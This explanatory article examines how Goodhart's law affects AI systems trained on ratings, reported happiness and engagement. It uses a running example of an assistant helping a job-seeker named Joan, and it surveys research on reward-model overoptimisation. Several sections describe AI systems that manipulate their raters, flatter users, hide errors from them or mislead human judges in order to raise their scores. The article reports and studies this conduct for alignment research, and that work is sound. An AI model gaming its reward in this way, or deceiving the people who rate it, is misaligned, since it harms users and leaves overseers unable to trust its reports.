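# Goodhart's law and measured human values: approval, reported happiness and choice as targets

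## What a measure of human values is, and how it can be moved

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its meaning once somebody uses it as a target. It began as a remark about the money supply, and people have since applied it to exam results, hospital stays and crime figures. It also applies to artificial intelligence, because developers train and judge AI systems by signals that stand in for what people value, such as ratings, survey answers and clicks. These signals come from people, and a system that talks with people can change them as well as serve them.

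The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) lists among its conference volumes. He wrote that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to the first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks had targeted the monetary aggregates with the steadiest relation to national income, and by 1975 that relation had broken down worst for the aggregates they targeted. The wording that most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

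Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, arrived at a similar law, arguably before Goodhart. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure people will put on it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law adds to Goodhart's the possibility that an indicator can damage the thing it measures, as well as cease to measure it.

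### From an action to a recorded signal

Suppose Joan has lost her job and uses an AI assistant for budgets, job applications and letters to her landlord. The company that makes the assistant wants it to do her good and records three things. Joan can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each reply. On Sunday evenings, the app asks her how happy she is, from 0 to 10. The company also counts how often she comes back.

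Between anything the assistant does and any of these numbers lies a chain:

action → world → person → recorded signal

The assistant drafts a budget that may or may not leave Joan enough for the rent. Joan reads it, trusts or doubts it, feels relieved or uneasy, and then presses a button.

Three letters mark places on this chain. V is the intended value that the company chose its measure to track, such as Joan's well-being or the judgement she would reach after due thought. M is the measure, the observable signal that the company uses in place of V. θ (theta) is Joan's cognitive state, which includes her beliefs, emotions, preferences and anything else in her that affects how she evaluates an outcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use θ this way in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard mathematical model of a learning system, an action changes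 the state of the world, s, and one fixed rule scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the action change θ too, and they let the score depend on θ, so the same person can score the same event differently in a different frame of mind.

In this notation, the signal M(s, θ) and V are different functions of the same two variables. Joan's peace of mind is part of what the company wants to improve and also part of the instrument it reads.

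Nobody can measure V directly. It depends partly on future events, such as whether the rent gets paid in March, and partly on facts that Joan does not have. When the app asks its question, she mostly lacks the time and information for a considered judgement. Nor can a programmer write V down. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers it effectively impossible to capture complex human values directly in a single reward function, the rule that assigns a numerical score to what a system does. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) is motivated by the worry that even a slightly altered description of human values, once a system optimises the world for it, could produce a world worth little by the original values. So companies use signals that people give off instead.

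### Approval, reported happiness and choice

Approval is a judgement about the product. A company can ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply, or show two replies and ask which is better. The comparison sometimes uses a scale of five or eight steps, which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss. The rating is meant to measure quality, but it does so only as far as the person can judge it. Lambert notes that the preferred reply only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The assistant can raise Joan's approval by telling her that the budget she drafted is sound when it leaves her short of the rent. She has no way to check that evening, so she gives the reply a thumbs-up.

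For a happiness score, Joan rates her life instead of the product. The score should reflect how her life feels to her, and she is the best available judge of that. It can only do so if she uses the scale the same way each week and is asked at a fairly typical moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system that maximises experienced happiness moment by moment may have reason to change the person, though they take seriously its appeal as a target for designers. It takes very little to raise Joan's score. At five to six on Sunday, just before the question appears, the assistant shows her the kindest message anyone sent her that week. This raises her score by a point without changing how her Monday goes.

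Choices include clicks, purchases and return visits. They are used as a measure on the idea that people show what they want by what they do, which economists call revealed preference. Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, rely heavily on this measure. In those that learn by trial and reward, the reward at each step is generally the user's engagement at that step, so the user scores each step in whatever state of mind they are in at that moment. For Joan, the signal is repeat use. The assistant can raise it by spreading its help with the landlord's letter over four sessions when one would do, or by discouraging her from asking her sister, who used to help with such things. Real help may lower repeat use, since Joan would have less reason to open the app once she had a new job and a working budget.

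These families overlap. Someone who picks one of several pictures from an image generator is choosing a picture for her own use, but the company may treat her choice as a judgement of quality and train on it.

### How a rating becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. People cannot score every reply that a language model writes in training, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how people would judge the replies. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

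Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its replies and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, the language model replies to many prompts, the reward model scores each reply, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

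The fitting step usually assumes a simple rule about comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the common choice. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to query x, the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Equal scores give even odds. The higher-scoring option has about a 73 per cent chance of being chosen if it leads by one point, and 95 per cent if it leads by three. Training adjusts r until the odds fit the choices raters made. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

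The result is a measure of a measure, because a rater's judgement stands in for V and a model then predicts that judgement. Developers know that the prediction is only a proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an RLHF penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, and warns that a model which optimises the reward too hard may find replies that score well but that people do not prefer.

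RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. No program can check in that way whether a reply was tactful or whether advice suited Joan, so the score for these still comes from human judgement or a model's imitation of it.

A reward model also changes what the optimiser can influence. ("Optimiser" here means any system or process, including training, that selects actions because they raise the measure.) If developers freeze the reward model while the language model trains, the optimiser can exploit the reward model's errors but cannot add new ones. The optimiser can influence people again when developers gather fresh comparisons during training, or when they train on thumbs ratings from users like Joan. Lambert reports that some applications may feed such signals into training, while others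 use them only to compare models. Even a single paid comparison leaves a little room for influence, because the rater has to read the reply before judging it, and the text may change what the rater believes. A reward model that fits such comparisons closely may then score persuasive text highly.

### Four ways for a measure to come apart from its value

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four mechanisms. In all four, optimisation breaks the statistical relation between a goal (V) and its proxy (M). The end state is detachment, in which raising M no longer raises V.

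In the regressional variant, M equals V plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for noise. This happens with any inexact measure. Joan's top-rated reply probably had merit, but she may also have rated it highly because a call from an old friend had put her in a good mood that day.

In the extremal variant, a relation that held over the ordinary range fails when selection pushes far outside it. Either the rule was always too simple, or things work differently out there, as with a wind gauge that reads low above its design limit. Among most users, more visits may well go with more benefit, but a user who opens the app ninety times a day is probably in some kind of trouble.

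In the causal variant, someone intervenes on a measure because it correlates with a goal, and the intervention breaks the correlation. Happy people give high scores on Sundays, but the message at five to six raises the score without improving the week. Similarly, a teacher can alter the grades in the register without changing what students have learned.

The adversarial variant involves another party with its own aims. For example, a call-centre worker whose bonus depends on a satisfaction survey might plead with customers for a ten. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this variant. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

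Their simple model of the cobra effect fits the AI case closely. In the model, a regulator gives an agent a reason to raise a metric, and the agent raises it by changing Y, a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. In the AI case, the developer is the regulator, the assistant is the agent, and Joan's cognitive state θ is Y. The developer assumed that Joan would stay the same while the assistant improved, but the assistant raises its ratings by changing her. Unlike the cobra breeders, who knew what they were doing, the assistant need not intend this, because training that rewards M strengthens whatever raised M.

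### Finding an error and making one

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, because the measure is already wrong for some options and the search finds them. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, stresses that the optimiser need not be malicious. Even one that neutrally seeks a high proxy score will tend to choose options whose value the proxy overstates. In the essay's example, a machine learns to maximise smiles as a stand-in for happiness and ends up producing tiny molecular smiley faces. The essay concedes that nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which this effect occurs.

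A causal failure can occur even when M tracked V at first and that relation was understood with certainty. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a good model of the wind to site windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind. More data on how M used to track V will not prevent such a failure, although foreseeing the windmills' effect on the wind might.

A little algebra separates the two for Joan. Let her circumstances go from s₀ to s₁ while her cognitive state goes from θ₀ to θ₁. The change in her score is

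M(s₁, θ₁) − M(s₀, θ₀) = [M(s₁, θ₀) − M(s₀, θ₀)] + [M(s₁, θ₁) − M(s₁, θ₀)].

The first bracket is the change in Joan's circumstances, as the earlier Joan would have scored it. The second is the change in Joan herself, who now scores the same circumstances differently. If her Sunday score goes from 5 to 8, settling the rent might account for one point and the assistant's work on her mood and expectations for two. If an optimiser is rewarded for the total, a point in either bracket raises its reward equally. The company cannot calculate the split from its records because they don't contain M(s₁, θ₀), the score the earlier Joan would have given her new circumstances, and it can no longer survey the earlier Joan.

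Influence on the measure means raising M by changing the person or the process that produces it, without improving what M is about. It works through the second bracket, or through the recording itself if the app logs a thumbs-up that nobody gave. But the second bracket also contains good changes. If the assistant explains how interest on a debt compounds, Joan may come to prefer frank budgets to soothing ones, and relief from depression is a change in θ that most people would want for its own sake. Carroll and colleagues show that formal structure alone may not be enough to distinguish good influence from bad. They keep the mathematics of an example of objectionable influence but change the story around it, and the influence begins to look desirable. Raising M through the first bracket does not guarantee a benefit either. For example, the letter in four instalments raises repeat use without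 changing what Joan wants.

Some tactics belong to both kinds. The false reassurance about the budget is a case of sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. It relies on a weakness Joan already had, her inability to check the figures, and gives her a new belief, that the rent is safe. The company can easily undo that belief by showing her the shortfall, and she will take back her thumbs-up. It is much harder to undo months in which the assistant has changed what she expects of a budget, or whom she trusts to check one, because the assistant has then helped shape the judgement the company would be consulting.

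## Why stronger optimisation separates a measure from its value

Selection that only finds errors, and influences nobody, is the simpler case. Suppose Joan's assistant drafts many replies to one question, a frozen reward model scores them, and she sees only the winner. Each draft has a real worth to her, V, and a score

M = V + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error in the score. Picking the draft with the highest M is a simple kind of optimisation, and it gets stronger as the number of drafts grows. Whether Joan gains from that depends on how big the rare errors are, and on whether big errors tend to fall on bad drafts.

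### Choosing the highest score

In the mildest case V and ξ are independent, each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, and their variances are σV² and σξ². To find the expected worth of a draft that scored m, look for the number k that makes the remainder V − kM uncorrelated with M:

Cov(V, M) − k·Var(M) = 0.

Because V and ξ are independent, Cov(V, M) = σV² and Var(M) = σV² + σξ², so k = σV² / (σV² + σξ²). With normal variables of this kind, no correlation means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever M is, and

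E[V | M = m] = m·σV² / (σV² + σξ²).

If worth and error vary equally across drafts, we should expect half of a draft's lead over the average score to reflect its worth. A draft that scores 4 points above average is then worth about 2 points more than average, and the other 2 points are error.

Selecting harder still gets Joan a better draft here. With both variances set to 1, the best-scoring of 100 drafts has an average score of about 3.5 and an average value of about 1.8. For the best-scoring of 10,000, the averages are about 5.4 and 2.7. The gap between score and value grows by about half, and so does the benefit to Joan. However, the score becomes less reliable for ranking the top drafts. The correlation between M and V is 0.71 across all drafts but only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove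 that for normal errors this correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this situation benign because V keeps rising even as M becomes less useful for telling the top drafts apart.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that V and ξ are independent. If c is their covariance, the fraction becomes (σV² + c) / (σV² + σξ² + 2c). It stays positive as long as V varies more than the error. If the error varies more and tends to be largest where V is lowest, the fraction can be negative. With σV² = 1, σξ² = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a draft that scores 4 is probably worse than average. A rater who overrates soothing replies that leave too little for rent would make errors like this.

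### Rare and enormous errors

The probability of a normally distributed error falls very fast as the error gets larger. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers have a combined fortune of ten billion pounds, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it. Height has a light tail, so two strangers with a combined height of over four metres are probably both tall. When the error in M has a heavier tail than V, an extreme M nearly always comes from an extreme error and an ordinary V.

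Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for cases where error and value are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's. As the bar for M rises without limit, the expected V of the options that clear it returns to the average of all options. If the error's tail is instead thinner than exponential and V has no ceiling, expected V rises without limit too.

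El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through cases where V has a ceiling and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, V rises and then stays flat however much higher M goes. With power-law errors, whose tails are heavier, V rises at first, then falls back towards the 0.5 that random choice would give. This happens because an option with low V needs a larger error to pass the selection threshold, and power-law errors that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Among the options that pass, the highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to the worse ones.

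El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this. Where errors of this kind are possible, it becomes risky to select a fraction of the options smaller than roughly the ratio of the error's spread to the value's. A measure that correlates 0.9 with the value supports choosing roughly the top half. A correlation of 0.99 supports choosing the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely would take 0.99995. The rule depends on V having a ceiling. If V also has a heavy tail, and a thicker one than the error's, M remains an excellent guide at the extreme. Even when both tails were power laws and the error's was thicker, selection in one of their simulations became harmful only at about the best option in four million.

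The reassuring results depend largely on the error being independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. Yet selection on M can never raise V far above 1, because only the middling options have errors and so almost all the extreme scores come from them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every V, but its tail is thickest where V is lowest. Selection on M then drives V down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi find a case in which large errors go with small values and V sinks to its minimum. It sinks faster when the error's tail is lighter, contrary to the intuition that heavier tails are worse.

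Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are in practice, using two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter one called Starling. They scored tens of thousands of random strings and of texts written by a chat model, and also searched for strings with extremely high rewards. The scores looked roughly normal overall, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, and the search found nothing extreme. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the tests measured M and not ξ. They are also weak evidence about approval from live users, where a rare reply might move someone a great deal.

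### Leaving something out

An error can also come from what the measure omits. For instance, Joan's company records nothing that shows whether she still talks to her sister about money. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens to the omitted things when an optimiser works on the rest. In their model, the person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The optimiser's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

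If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score better.

Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The company tells the system to raise only revenue and engagement. This helps at first because those two started low, and the total reaches 20 when all four stand at 5. The system continues because its own score is still rising. When diversity and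 well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

The main theorem generalises the decline to any fixed objective that omits an attribute, under two conditions. First, a big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure this if each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, and if a further unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If both conditions hold, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included. The result holds for any optimisation method that pushes the objective as high as it will go.

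These conditions can fail. An omitted attribute may be tolerable even at its lowest level, or may not compete with the others for anything. Joan's choice of font size, for example, is safe. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the decline begins. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* credits Neth (2026) with the further objection that the model covers only objectives that leave attributes out. A measure might include everything people care about and still be too simple.

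*Fragility of Value* addresses part of that objection with a model in which an objective can be right almost everywhere. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, so there are four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A system gives the first three settings the same values as people do but values the crash at 1. Its values would pass any test that tolerates an error in one case out of four, and a strong optimiser of those values would choose the crash. The paper proves that, in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, only a test that allows no disagreement can exclude every such objective. The proof concerns which objectives could pass a test, though, and training need not produce the worst of them.

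### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this effect come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can optimise a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold scores. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of them. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

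The researchers then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. To track how far the output had moved from where it began, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed

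best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

with α and β fitted to each set-up. In the best-of-n formula the score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. All the while the proxy score goes on rising.

With larger proxies and more comparisons, the gold score peaked higher and declined more gently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score began to fall at about the same distance. Gao and colleagues also derived the formula for normal errors given above, and noticed that if independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. It fell, so there must have been another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is dependence, meaning that replies which exploit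 the proxy's errors also tend to be bad, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's models.

The gold scores came from a model, so the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's, which limits what they can show about people. They also leave out the effect that replies can have on a person's standards, because no reply could change how the gold model scored.

Later experiments have mostly kept this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. It varies the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and records the highest gold score that each proxy can support. That peak grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In its pure form, this law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 360,000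 raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent. The fit is close, but with the smallest proxy and noisy labels a plain logarithm fits about as well. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. They also report, from their review of the literature, that the rise and fall appears when developers train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

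### When effort can go into influence

The errors discussed so far existed before optimisation began, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang include one simulation in which the system affects the person. A user's true taste is a point on a line. The system recommends a point, the user asks for something higher or lower, and her requests drift towards what she has already seen. The designers choose a setting for the system using a model of the user that underestimates this drift. In the model, her own taste counts for as much as 50 past recommendations, when the true figure is 5.

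Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 out of a possible 56,539 on real satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real platforms, and the numbers depend on an invented user.

The simulated system can only adjust its recommendations. A more capable system may also be able to influence the user directly, and would then have to divide its effort between the two. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents in a cyber-security evaluation seemed mainly motivated by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

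An invented example, with figures from no study, shows how such a division can go. The assistant has an amount of effort B. It spends x on real improvement, such as checking Joan's budget, and y on influence, such as making her feel well looked after, with x + y = B. Real improvement has diminishing returns, and influence does Joan a little harm while it raises her rating:

V = 2√x − 0.1y

M = V + 0.35y = 2√x + 0.25y

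The assistant maximises M. One more unit of real improvement adds 1/√x to M, and one more unit of influence adds 0.25. Real improvement adds more to M until x = 16, where 1/√x falls to 0.25. The assistant therefore puts all its effort into real improvement up to B = 16, and every unit beyond that into influence.

| Effort B | Real improvement x | Influence y | Measure M | Value V | Highest V available |
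|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 25 | 16 | 9 | 10.25 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 50 | 16 | 34 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 16 | 84 | 29 | −0.4 | 20 |

At B = 100 the assistant has a rating of 29 and leaves Joan slightly worse off than if she had no help, although the same effort could have given her a benefit of 20. Its objective is the same as at B = 9, but it has used up the easy ways to be useful and still has effort left.

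Suppose the company tests the assistant while B is below 16. M and V will agree exactly in every test. More tests of the same kind will only make the company more confident, because the assistant doesn't yet use influence. Good behaviour in a weak optimiser is therefore poor evidence about a strong one. The weak one may behave well because influence isn't worthwhile at its level, and its record looks the same as that of an assistant that would never use influence.

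*Take Goodhart Seriously*, a position paper by Maier, Maier and David (2025), goes further and argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, which is too strong as a general rule. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n curve on samples of up to 1,000 replies and used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. They could do this because they had the gold score and because the curve already showed signs of bending in the range they had seen. In the example with Joan, there is no such sign below 16. The company could still estimate the threshold if it knew the 0.25, but it couldn't learn that number by watching the assistant behave well and would have to try out influence on purpose and measure how much it raises the rating.

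Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a similar problem in employment in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher rewarded for test scores may spend more time preparing students for the test and less encouraging their curiosity. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do best with a weak bonus or a flat wage. This works because the employee has reasons besides pay to do some of the unmeasured work.

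In the multitask model, a stronger bonus makes the employee's distortion worse. For Joan's assistant, multiplying M by ten changes nothing, since both kinds of effort become ten times as rewarding. The distortion grows instead with B, the amount of effort the assistant can apply. The remedy of a flat wage also works differently here, because giving every reply the same score would leave the assistant with no training signal from ratings. It would have to rely on whatever good habits it had from earlier training, as the teacher relies on conscience.

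### How costly influence has to be

The example assumes that influence takes little effort, and the argument depends on that assumption. If g is the amount a unit of influence adds to M, after subtracting the harm that shows up in the rating, the switch comes at x = 1/g². That is 16 for g = 0.25, 100 for g = 0.1 and 400 for g = 0.05. Making influence less effective delays the switch, but enough effort will still reach it as long as g stays above zero and the returns on real work keep shrinking towards zero.

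The switch never comes if g is zero or negative, as it would be if Joan noticed attempts to influence her and marked the assistant down by at least as much as they gained. It also never comes if real improvement always adds more than influence does. If V had an extra 0.3x term, for instance, each further unit of real improvement would add more than 0.3, compared with 0.25 for influence. This might describe a long project with plenty still to fix, but probably not a single answer to a simple question, which soon has little left to improve.

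If influence takes a fixed amount of effort before it works, the assistant switches to it later but suddenly. Suppose the assistant must spend 36 units of effort learning what moves Joan before it can influence her rating. Using influence then gives a higher rating only when (√B − 4)² exceeds 36, so the assistant switches at B = 100 instead of 16. Just below 100, it puts everything into real improvement, and both M and V are close to 20. Just above, it puts 16 units into real improvement, 36 into learning about her and 48 into influence. V drops to 3.2, but M is still about 20, so the rating doesn't reveal the switch.

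The effect of influence may also have a limit, because people can become only so pleased with an assistant. If only the first 20 units of influence have any effect, the assistant returns to real work after using them. At B = 100, it then spends 80 units on real improvement and V is 15.9. Joan loses about a fifth of what she could have had, but V starts rising again. The collapse in the table therefore happens only if influence is worth using and keeps working at the same rate.

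The assumption that g is constant may be the least safe. A more capable assistant is likely to be better at both budgets and persuasion, and better at avoiding the clumsy flattery that Joan would notice and punish. If g is negative for today's assistant because she sees through its flattery, it could become positive for a stronger successor, even if Joan and the way the company collects her ratings stay the same.

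## How training on approval rewards misleading the rater

When Joan rates her assistant's work, she scores what she believes happened. Suppose the assistant submits a benefits claim for her while she is out. She sees only a message that the claim has gone in, and she presses thumbs-up. She would do the same if the website had crashed and the assistant had sent that message anyway, so training on her rating can't favour a submitted claim over a lost one. If the assistant had told her about the crash, she might well have pressed thumbs-down.

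### Scoring a belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues work out what follows from this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their rater doesn't see the full course of events s. She sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind it. If G(s) is what a course of events is really worth to her, she rates it at

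G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over every course of events s′ that she considers possible. When she compares two observations, she follows the Bradley-Terry rule, but with G_obs in place of G. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as choices between the events themselves. With enough comparisons it learns G_obs, and it trains the assistant to make G_obs as high as possible. Here the average of G is V, and the average of G_obs is M.

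The rater can err in two directions. Call the average amount by which she overrates an assistant's work E⁺, and the average amount by which she underrates it E⁻. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an assistant with a reference assistant:

- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher than for the reference, and so is M.
- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower than for the reference, and so is V.

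They prove that if the assistant that scores highest under RLHF differs from the truly best one, it must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that neither assistant is best by both standards. Every assistant satisfies M = V + E⁺ − E⁻. The assistant that scores highest under RLHF has a higher M and a lower V than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

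Lang and colleagues illustrate both with an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only the log. The figures here are invented. A working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −1, and doing nothing 0. Attempts work half the time, so an honest attempt is worth 2.5 on average, and the user's scores for it also average 2.5.

Now suppose the assistant can suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −4, because the user doesn't know that she has something to fix. It leaves an empty log, just as doing nothing does. If she thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that an empty log hides a failure, she scores it at −0.4. Successes still show up in the log, so hiding errors scores 2.8 on average, more than the honest attempt, although its true average value is only 1. Training will teach the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The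 honest attempt scores higher only if she thinks the chance that an empty log hides a failure is above 25 per cent.

Overjustification can arise when an assistant installs a program that shows no output if all goes well. The assistant can switch on a long, detailed log to prove that the installation worked, but the user dislikes reading it, so a success is then worth 4 to her instead of 6. The quiet attempt is worth 2.5 on average and the detailed one 1.5. However, a quiet success leaves the same empty log as doing nothing. If the user thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an empty log means a quiet success, she scores it at 1.2. The quiet attempt's average score is then 0.1, below the detailed one's 1.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

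A more trusting user doesn't help either. At 50 per cent, she gives an empty log a 3, and the assistant does best by installing nothing. With these figures, the quiet attempt never gets the top score, however much she trusts the assistant.

An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant tended to behave would get the scores right on average, but no real rater is in that position. Developers could instead build a model of the rater's beliefs into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the assistant learned the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine what the rater wanted. The method also requires the developer to know what each rater believes after seeing a given log.

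### A test with human judges

The best-known early experiment on this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether ordinary training would make a model better at convincing people that it was right when it was wrong. The experiment used small models that are now several generations old.

In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One was trained to imitate human judgements of such arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with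 a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

After training, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as right, went up in all three set-ups:

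| Set-up | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put no less effort into checking the work produced after training. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. The arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more plausible. The faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that judges wrote.

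*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious problems in the original study's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training program cut them off after fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward models were not given the passages. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so a persuasive argument was about the only thing training could reward.

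Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, full passages for both models and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original, it had stayed near 50, the level of guessing. They did not rerun the human study or the other question-answering version. In the programming task, the cuts affected about a third of the problems, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there.

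Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting off long texts is common outside the richest laboratories. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long article either.

The critique doesn't change the finding that the judges were fooled more often, but the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect by default. It better supports a narrower claim, which fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, that training improves the presentation when the model can't do the task and the scorer can't tell. Training may improve the work itself if the model can do the task and the scorer has the text.

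*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-8B, a small open model, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The model acted as the assistant in a simulated shop where customers could see only prices and had to ask it about everything else. When it had no information about a feature the customer wanted, the share of replies in which it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent after the training. When its data showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent.

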